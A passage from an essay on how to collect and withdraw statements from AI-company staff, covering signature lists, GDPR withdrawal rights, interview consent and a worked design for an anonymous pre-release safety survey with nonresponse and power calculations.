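Anyone who is undecided about being named has good reason to start anonymously, because a speaker can add her name later but can't become anonymous again once others have copied the named statement. Two of the Meta employees who gave information to the US Senate added their names later.

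People can copy a list of signatures within hours of its publication. akrolsmir saved the "Pacing the Frontier" list on 28 July, the day it came out, with 1,134 signatures. A version of the letter's website from the next day shows 1,171, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 that afternoon. If someone on the saved list asked the organisers to remove her name, they could take it off their website but not out of the copy. Anyone could then compare the two lists to see who had left, so removing a name might attract more attention than leaving it.

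The copy is also going out of date. It lists Coxon at Anthropic and Bilal Chughtai at Google, but both had left by mid-September, according to *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026). It also lists Jasmine Wang at OpenAI, which dismissed her in the autumn. These entries were correct in July, and neither Coxon nor Chughtai has softened his views. Chughtai wrote on leaving that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. But a reader who took the list as current would think both men were still criticising the industry from inside it.

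About 2.4 million people in Venezuela signed a petition for a referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez. IPTF describes how, in 2004, Luis Tascón, a member of the National Assembly, put the signers' names and identity numbers on his website, and public-sector workers on the list lost their jobs. The organisers could not have protected those workers by removing names from their own records, because Tascón controlled the published copy.

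### Unnamed signatures that nobody can withdraw

Unnamed signatures can be impossible to withdraw because nobody can prove whose they are. Suppose one of the unnamed signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" changes her mind a month later, after the organisers have deleted her details. They could remove any one of the hundreds of identical unnamed lines, but they can't tell whether she signed at all. If they accepted requests from anyone with a Google email address, employees who disliked the letter could reduce its total by withdrawing signatures they had never given.

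For the same reason, if she later says publicly that she was one of the unnamed signers, the organisers can't confirm it.

The organisers of a declaration on AI and mathematics found a way to make signatures withdrawable without keeping email addresses for long. The Leiden Declaration's *Privacy notice* (2026) describes the process for people who sign by email:

1. The signer clicks a link sent to her institutional address, which proves that she controls it.
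2. Seven days after approving the signature, the organisers delete the full address from its record. They keep the part that names the institution, and a fingerprint of the address calculated with a secret key.
3. To withdraw, the signer verifies the same address again, and the organisers use the fingerprint to find her signature.
4. They blank her public entry and delete the fingerprint and the institution's address.

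This works well for the declaration because its signers are named anyway. It would be riskier for unnamed staff, since a leaked key would reveal who they are.

The website could avoid this by showing each signer a long random code once and storing only a scrambled version beside her entry. Whoever presents the code can withdraw the signature or claim it, and a staff directory would not help anyone guess it. But if the signer loses the code, she can no longer withdraw her signature, and if her employer finds the code on her laptop, it is evidence that she signed.

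### What existing rules allow

Researchers, archivists and journalists all have rules about taking statements back. They usually allow it before publication but restrict it afterwards.

US federal rules on human research require researchers to tell participants that they may stop at any time without penalty, but federal guidance lets researchers keep and analyse what they collected before a participant left. Interview studies often set a date after which participants can't withdraw their answers, because by then the researchers have begun to combine them with other people's. Once a study reports that 40% of interviewees were worried, nobody can remove one person's contribution from the copies already in circulation.

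Withdrawal also requires some link between a person and her answers. The AI Spend Index, a data-collection project at Stanford, promises to correct or delete identifiable data in its active research datasets within 30 days of a request. The request has to come from the email address associated with the submission. Anyone running a staff survey that doesn't store email addresses couldn't make this promise, and should tell people so before they submit their answers.

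Oral historians, who record people's memories for archives, usually rely on a signed release. The speaker holds the copyright in her words until she signs it over, often after reading the transcript. She can also set conditions, such as closing the interview to the public for ten years. After signing, she generally needs the archive's agreement to withdraw the interview. A ten-year closure might suit a history of OpenAI, but a warning about next month's model would reach the public too late to be useful.

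Journalists tend to give sources less control. Many won't let a source see her quotes before publication, as Brookshire explains in *What to expect when you're expecting to be interviewed*. Previews are more common in Germany and Switzerland, where some politicians have used them to demand changes to their quotes.

The Swiss public broadcaster, SRG SSR, goes further and lets some people withdraw an interview. Under its *Withdrawal of interviews*, a person who can't agree with the broadcaster on how it will use the interview may withdraw it, but the broadcaster may still report the information in indirect speech. The person must give a reason, and the broadcaster can ignore a withdrawal made so late that it endangers the programme. The right is narrower for politicians, managers and others who are used to the media.

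This distinction would suit AI staff quite well. A junior engineer who has never given an interview needs more chance to reconsider than a chief scientist does. But indirect speech gives the engineer little protection if the broadcaster reports something only she could have known.

### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people stronger rights over their data, with wide exceptions. Three of its articles matter most here:

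- Article 7(3) lets a person withdraw consent at any time, and requires this to be as easy as giving it. Anything the organiser lawfully did before then remains lawful.
- Article 17 requires an organiser to erase the data after such a withdrawal if it has no other legal ground for keeping them. An organiser that has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold them that the person wants links and copies erased. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, and for archives and research that erasure would seriously impair.
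- Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to exempt journalism and academic, artistic and literary work from many of the rules where necessary. The details therefore vary from country to country.

A signer's rights depend on who publishes her name and on what legal basis. The organisers of the Leiden Declaration rely on consent to display names, so a signer can withdraw hers under Article 7(3) of the GDPR. Because one organiser is based in Poland, a signer in San Francisco should also have this right. If she withdrew, a newspaper that had already quoted her from the list could probably keep the quotation. The GDPR may not apply to an American organiser with no presence in Europe, and the signer may then have only the rights the organiser promised her.

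Employers seldom rely on consent for staff surveys, because employees can't easily refuse their employer and so may not consent freely. A company is more likely to claim a legitimate interest in running the survey. An employee would then have a right to object but no automatic right to withdraw, and the company could refuse the objection if it had compelling reasons.

### Whether staff should be able to withdraw

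Circumstances can change in ways a speaker couldn't have predicted. An engineer who signs a letter in July may be applying in December for a job at a company she criticised, or may have learned that the problem she described has been fixed. If she has changed her mind about the facts, an organiser can add a dated correction without hiding what she originally said. A correction does little for someone who still believes every word but can no longer risk being known for it.

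Consent given in a crisis may also be poor, as it probably was for the OpenAI staff who felt pressed to sign the November 2023 letter. Those who want permanent records can reply that people should be given time to think before publication. But a crisis doesn't always allow this, because a letter written to influence a decision is no use after the decision has been made.

A right to withdraw could also encourage more people to speak, but some may do so because they overestimate what it offers. An organiser who promises that "you can remove your name at any time" is misleading signers if copies of the list appear within hours. It would be more honest to promise removal only from the organiser's own website and to say that copies may survive elsewhere. Some people will then decline to sign, but they are the ones the misunderstanding would have harmed most.

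The most serious argument against letting people withdraw their signatures is that an employer can pressure them to do it. A company with as much leverage as OpenAI had over Daniel Kokotajlo, whose equity was at stake, could make removing a signature a condition of a settlement. If the organisers never remove names, an employee can truthfully tell her manager that she cannot have hers removed, so he has less reason to pressure her.

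This protection is incomplete, because a manager who can't get the name removed can still punish her for signing or demand that she publicly disown the letter. Her name would then be attached to both the statement and a retraction. For a frightened employee, quiet removal may be the least bad outcome. One compromise is to replace her name with a visible note that somebody withdrew, so that the company can't make the criticism disappear without readers noticing. Organisers could also speak to her privately first, although someone under pressure may not feel able to admit it.

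When someone withdraws a statement made by name, readers also lose evidence, and how much this matters depends on what the person said. If an engineer reported that nobody ran a containment test, an investigator can and should still check the logs after she withdraws the report. If she only gave her opinion that the company was reckless, little remains to check once she takes it back. It is therefore reasonable to give people more freedom to withdraw opinions than factual claims, particularly when the claim concerns a danger to others.

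### How withdrawals skew a collection

Critics of an employer usually have more reason to withdraw their statements than people who praise it. Suppose a website publishes 20 critical statements and 20 favorable ones. If 30% of the critics and 5% of the others later withdraw, 14 critical and 19 favorable statements remain. The critical share falls from 50% to 42% (14 of 33), even if nobody has changed their mind.

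A visible note for each withdrawal would help readers judge how much the withdrawals could have changed the share of critical statements. They would see 33 statements, 14 of them critical, and seven notes. If all seven withdrawn statements were critical, the original share was 21 out of 40, or 53%. If none were, it was 14 out of 40, or 35%. That range is wide, but it includes the true figure, and without the notes readers would not know that any statements were missing.

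Refusing withdrawal can also skew the collection, because some critics will never speak. Suppose all 20 content employees would speak on any terms, but only 10 of the 20 critics would speak without a right to withdraw. Critics would then make up 10 of the 30 speakers, or 33%, which is further from half than the 42% left after withdrawals. In this example, offering the right produces a more balanced collection unless at least 15 of the 20 critics would have spoken without it. Nobody has measured how many critics among AI staff would speak without this right, so an organiser could ask people who decline to take part whether it would have persuaded them.

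The total also doesn't show who withdrew. If the six critics who withdrew were all junior staff, the remaining 14 would make it look as if mainly senior researchers were concerned.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What the speaker gains | What readers lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period before publication | A chance to pull out before anyone copies her name | Speed |
| Approval of the final text | A chance to correct errors and remove revealing details | Possibly her frankest remarks |
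| Removal of the name only | Some protection, if few people have seen the name | The chance to ask her questions |
| Dated correction | An accurate record of her present job or view | Nothing |
| Visible note that a statement was withdrawn | Removal of what she said | The content, but not the knowledge that it existed |
| Full deletion | The most privacy | The statement and any sign that it is missing |

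Deleting a staff member's survey answers at her request works well until the results are published, provided the organiser can still tell whose answers are whose. After publication, deletion can expose her, because a total that drops by one after her request reveals her answer. The organiser should therefore announce a closing date for withdrawals and leave the published totals unchanged. It can still delete her individual answers from its files after that date.

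A letter benefits most from a waiting period. The organisers could collect signatures privately, email every signer the final text and publish all the names together two days later. If the letter is urgent, even a few hours would help. The list should give the date of each signature and the signer's employer on that date, so that "Jacob Coxon, Anthropic" would remain accurate after he resigned. If someone withdraws later, the organisers can remove her name and add one to a public count of withdrawals. They should replace her name with "Anonymous" only if she still agrees with the letter and just wants to be less visible.

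For interviews, the speaker's approval of the final version is worth the delay, particularly when she has a confidentiality agreement and may want a lawyer to check what she has said. To reduce the risk that her edits make the interview bland, the interviewer can let her correct facts and remove identifying details but require a reason for cutting an opinion. The text or video should also carry the date of the conversation. For example, *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study published in May 2024, states that its interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024 and represent people's views at the time. Some of those views were therefore more than a year old at publication.

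Removing only the name rarely works for a filmed interview, because colleagues will recognise the speaker's face and voice. If a single passage worries her, cutting it may be enough. Cortico, a non-profit that hosts recorded conversations, replaces removed passages with a tone, according to its page *Can you redact something from a recording*. Listeners can hear that something is missing but can't recover what the speaker said.

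If the whole interview must be removed, the publisher can leave a notice in its place. Conveo, which provides software for research interviews, uses different notices for data removed at a participant's request and data removed under a retention policy. A site like frominside.ai could do the same, so that viewers wouldn't mistake a routine deletion for a critic backing down. If even a notice would endanger the speaker, for example because viewers remember whose video was there, the publisher could delete the page and report only the number of interviews withdrawn each year.

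## A worked design for a staff safety survey

An organiser has to settle the terms on names, follow-up and withdrawal before anyone answers, because changing them later would break a promise. Suppose a developer with 400 research staff plans to release a model in two months. The chief executive wants to know how many of the research staff think the model is unsafe to release, and why.

An anonymous survey of all 400 staff can estimate how many have safety concerns about the release. Finding out why also requires confidential interviews, because people's reasons are often technical and someone has to ask what they mean. Staff who want to argue openly for or against the release can add named statements, which the organiser collects separately.

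### Who runs it and who receives it

The company should hire an outside organiser, such as a university survey team, to hold all the data. The company supplies the staff list and helps with technical wording, but sees only totals. The contract should fix the questions and the publication date in advance, and let the organiser publish the results whatever they are.

AIWI developed its survey of AI staff with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies, so staff gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse. The organiser of a survey about one planned release can't offer that reassurance. Some respondents will want to stop the release and others will own shares whose value depends on it, and anonymity doesn't remove either motive.

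*Best Practices for Survey Research* (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), advises organisers to check first whether a survey is the right tool. If the chief executive wants to know whether a safeguard works, the company should test it, because a survey can only show what staff believe about it.

The organiser should invite all 400, because sampling 100 of them would save little work and make the estimate less precise. The organiser should also check the list's coverage, or how much of the intended population is on it, which AAPOR (2023) treats as one of the most important things to consider. If 60 contractors who attack the model all day to find its weaknesses aren't on the payroll, a payroll list would miss some of the people who know the model best.

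### Which question goes where

| What the company wants to know | Where to ask | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model safe enough to release? | Anonymous survey | A "no" could damage someone's career |
| Have you kept quiet about a concern? | Anonymous survey | A "yes" is embarrassing as well as risky |
| Which test went wrong, and where is the record? | Confidential interview | Somebody has to check the details |
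| Can an attacker get past this safeguard? | Confidential interview with people who built or attacked it | The answer is worth little without knowing the person's expertise |
| Who will argue for a delay in front of the board? | Named statement | Directors will want to question them |

### Wording and answer options

Besides the question about keeping quiet, the anonymous form could have five questions:

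1. On what you know today, is the model safe enough to release on the planned date with the planned safeguards? (Yes; no; I don't know enough to judge)
2. If the company releases it as planned, how likely is it to contribute to a serious incident within 12 months? (Below 0.1%; 0.1–1%; 1–5%; 5–20%; 20–50%; above 50%; I can't judge)
3. What is your main concern about the release, if any? (A list, with "none" and "other")
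4. How many hours have you spent using or testing the model? (None; under 10; 10–50; over 50)
5. Do you work mainly on safety, security or testing? (Yes; no)

The form should define "serious incident", for example as one that kills someone or causes more than $10 million in damage. A plain title such as "Survey on the planned release" avoids hinting at the answer the company hopes for.

The general question comes before the list of concerns because specific questions can influence the answer to a general one that follows, according to AAPOR. People filling in a form themselves tend to pick the first option, so half of the staff should see "no" before "yes".

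The probability scale goes down to 0.1%, lower than the 1% that METR recommended to Anthropic, because a 1% chance of a disaster is enough to make many people oppose a release. Asking for both a verdict and a probability shows what staff disagree about. If those who answer "yes" give similar probabilities to those who answer "no", the two groups agree about the danger but differ on how much is acceptable.

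Small changes in wording can greatly alter a survey's results. In a survey of how AI tools had affected people's work, METR (2026) found that respondents reported a median threefold gain when asked about speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain when asked about the value of their work. METR thinks people commonly have speed in mind even when a survey's designer cares about value. The organiser of the safety survey should therefore first test the form on about eight researchers and ask each what they took "safe enough" to mean, since some may think of customers misusing the model and others of the model escaping control.

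Open questions have a different weakness, in that they can miss concerns that respondents hold but don't rank first. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* When asked what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The other 97% did not necessarily think the risk was negligible, since they were naming only their biggest worry. In the AI Impacts survey, which asked for a probability, the average answer for extinction or lasting severe harm was 18%, according to SMARTmania. Different people answered the two surveys, so wording may explain only part of the contrast.

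A free-text box could also identify its writer. The organiser can build the list of concerns from the trial interviews and collect detailed explanations in the confidential interviews.

### What the organiser promises

The invitation should make only promises that the organiser can keep:

- Taking part is voluntary, and you can skip any question.
- Nobody, including the organiser, can link your answers to you. For the same reason, nobody can find and delete them after you submit them.
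- The company will receive totals only, and none for small groups.
- The organiser will publish the results on a fixed date, whatever they are.
- Please use your own device and a private network.

AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to let people decide freely whether to take part. A manager who chases staff for replies makes the survey feel compulsory, so reminders should come from the organiser. The code also tells researchers to consider what readily available AI tools could work out from anything they disclose.

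Individual survey links would make the promise of anonymity hard to believe. 1KA's *How to Ensure Anonymity in an Online Employee Survey?* warns that respondents may notice them. But personal invitations seem to do little harm. In *Effects of Personalized Versus Generic Implementation of an Intra-Organizational Online Survey*, Mueller, Straatmann and colleagues (2014) compared a personal invitation and password with a general invitation among 815 employees. They found no substantial difference in how anonymous people felt, and no significant difference in response rates or answers. In a sexual assault survey of 9,673 people, Griggs, Berzofsky and colleagues found that personalised greetings raised the response rate with negligible effect on data quality.

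The organiser can therefore greet each researcher by name but give everyone the same link. One-time tokens with blind signatures would keep out outsiders and duplicate responses. A password tied to a name would make the survey confidential rather than anonymous, though it might not have bothered the employees in Mueller's study.

### Interviews by an outsider

The outsider could interview 30 people, half chosen at random from the staff list and half chosen because they ran the important tests. For its study of how its staff use Claude, Anthropic instead interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and quick responders may have stronger opinions than their colleagues. Random selection also gives critics some protection, because being seen with the interviewer doesn't identify someone as a critic.

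The interviewer knows who is speaking but not how they answered the survey. She should ask everyone the same opening questions, then follow up on whatever they raise. Once she has no more questions, she should destroy the link between names and notes, as AAPOR's code requires when identifiers are no longer needed.

An investigation can expose an interviewee even if the interviewer never mentions a name. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a case in which an employee reports a concern to an auditor and the auditor investigates the employee's organisation soon afterwards. The timing alone suggests that someone made a report. The paper proposes making some of the auditor's decisions random, so that a report is not the only possible explanation for an investigation.

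Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody on the containment team has complained. If the outsider inspects only teams with complaints, he can infer from an inspection that somebody did. If she also inspects half of the teams without complaints, an inspection raises his estimate only to 18%. The extra inspections take time, but some may find problems that nobody reported.

### Named statements

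Staff who want to make a named statement should use a separate website that opens after the survey closes. Everyone should receive the link in a separate email. A button on the survey's last page would be more convenient, but someone could then use the timing to match a statement to a set of answers.

Paper surveys have long used the same separation. *Web material accompanying The International Handbook of Survey Methodology* recommends a separate return envelope for names and addresses, so that a questionnaire opened by accident in the post doesn't reveal who filled it in. The safety survey needs a stricter version, in which even someone who opens both envelopes can't match them.

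Each speaker should approve the final text of their statement and be able to withdraw it until a stated date. The company shouldn't treat the number of statements as a second vote. If it did, managers might press staff to support the release by name, and anyone who stayed silent would stand out.

### What 43 out of 240 can show

Suppose 240 of the 400 complete the survey. Asked whether the model is safe enough, 152 say "yes", 43 say "no" and 45 say they don't know enough to judge. The "no" share is 18% of all who answered, or 22% of those with an opinion. Both figures are correct, so the organiser should publish the counts.

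The chief executive can't work out from either figure what share of all 400 think the model is unsafe, because 160 people did not answer. From the data alone, the share could be anywhere from 11% (43 out of 400), if none of those 160 think so, to 51% (203 out of 400), if all of them do.

A conventional margin of error would hide this. For 240 answers, it would be about 5 points, suggesting a range of 13% to 23%. But that margin measures the chance error from drawing a random sample. The organiser invited everyone, so the uncertainty comes from the people who chose not to answer.

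The range widens as the response rate falls. About a tenth of the people contacted for the AI Impacts survey responded, and their median answer was 10%, so the share of everyone contacted who would have given a probability of 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. Readers of Mills's story on staff who think unreleased models are too dangerous to release can't work out even a range like this, because they don't know how many people she approached.

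AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2016) notes that a response rate alone can't show how much error non-response causes, or whether it causes any. The reason people didn't answer matters more. In the Bangladeshi factories, 63% of workers responded, and Boudreau and colleagues say that nearly all the others were people they couldn't reach by phone. That is less worrying than if the other 37% had refused to discuss their supervisor.

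### Narrowing the range

The surest way to narrow the range is to get more answers, and each additional 40 would narrow it by ten points. The company can give people time to respond during working hours. The organiser can send reminders by different routes and at different times of day, as AAPOR recommends, and use the postcard method to skip people who have already answered.

If 160 people still haven't answered, the organiser can concentrate on a random sample of them:

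1. It picks 40 of the 160 at random, phones them and asks them to fill in the same anonymous form through a second shared link.
2. Suppose 30 do so, and 9 of them (30%) say the model isn't safe enough.
3. Applied to all 160, that rate gives 48 people. Adding the original 43 makes 91 out of 400, or 23%.
4. The ten who still don't answer could all say "no", or none of them could. That puts the total between 20% and 30%.
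5. The luck of choosing those 40 people adds about 5 points at either end, for a range of roughly 15% to 35%.

The 40 phone calls halved the width of the original range. In this example, the people who were slow to answer were more worried than the others, which the first 240 responses couldn't have shown.

Weighting, which adjusts results to match the known make-up of the staff, takes less work but assumes that people who didn't answer think like colleagues in the same group who did. Suppose 90 of the 400 staff work on safety, security or testing, and 80 of them answered, 24 with "no". Among the other 310, 160 answered, 19 with "no". Safety staff are over-represented, and correcting for this lowers the estimate from 18% to 16%. But if enough people in both groups didn't answer because they were frightened, 16% is further from the truth than 18%.

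The organiser can also publish a range based on a stated assumption. If non-respondents would be between half and twice as likely as respondents to say "no", the share of all 400 who would say "no" is between 14% and 25%. A reader who finds that assumption too generous can replace it with another.

### Testing whether anonymity changes the answers

To test whether anonymity makes a difference, the organiser could randomly give half the staff an anonymous survey and the other half a confidential one with the same questions. Both promises would have to be true, so the organiser would need to record names in the confidential version.

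The invitation should be the same for both groups, and the privacy terms should appear only after people open the form. Otherwise, the anonymous version might attract more worried people, and the organiser would mistake a difference in who answered for a difference in candour. The organiser should also count how many people leave when they see the terms.

Suppose the confidential version would produce 15% "no" answers and the anonymous version 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of answers needed in each group is roughly:

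n = 7.85 × [0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.15)² ≈ 250

This developer doesn't have 500 research staff. With 240 answers, or 120 in each group, its chance of detecting the difference would be about 49%. It could reliably detect only a doubling, from 15% to 30%. Even if all 400 answered, the chance of detecting the smaller difference would be about 71%.

Pooling several companies would solve this. Three developers of the same size, with the same 60% response rate, would supply 720 answers. The organiser should randomise within each company, compare the two versions there and then average the differences across companies. If the organiser combined all the answers instead, and the most worried company happened to have more people in the anonymous group, the result would exaggerate the effect of anonymity.

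The average could still be wrong for a particular company. If anonymity raised the figure by 20 points at a company where staff feared managers and had no effect at another, the average of 10 points would be wrong for both. Staff at different companies would also be judging different models, so the question would have to be about each company's next planned release.

More "no" answers in the anonymous version wouldn't prove that it was more accurate, so the organiser could add an embarrassing question whose true total the company already knows, such as whether respondents missed the deadline for compulsory security training. If records show that 20% missed it, and 18% admit this in the anonymous version but 9% in the confidential one, staff are probably answering the anonymous version more honestly. This check works best when nearly everyone responds, because the records cover all staff.

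There appears to be no published test of this kind at an AI developer. The nearest precedent is the factory study by Boudreau and colleagues, who preregistered it and randomly assigned workers at one company to nine combinations of survey methods. They also tried having the interviewer chat about family and hobbies first, which didn't significantly increase reporting. Mueller and colleagues compared ways of inviting people, which is a smaller change than recording their names.

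I would keep the release survey anonymous for everyone and test the effect of confidentiality in a pooled survey at another time. If confidentiality does make people hold back, giving half the staff a confidential version of the release survey would make its figure less reliable just when the company needs it.

### Questions to ask about a published survey

Most of these questions are about what AAPOR's code requires researchers to disclose when they release results. The AI worker survey that Mousicos reported falls short on the second question.

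1. Who paid for the survey, who ran it, and could either of them have stopped publication?
2. Who was eligible, how did the organiser find them, and how did it check that they were real staff answering once?
3. How many people received an invitation, and how many answered? What would the result be if everyone else had said the opposite?
4. What were the exact question and answer options, and what did people read just before them?
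5. Who could have linked an answer to a name, and what did respondents believe about this?
6. Did anyone remove, recheck or reinterpret answers, and did the same rule apply to welcome and unwelcome ones?
7. When did people answer, and what had just happened at the company?
8. Does the headline describe the people who answered, or a larger group?
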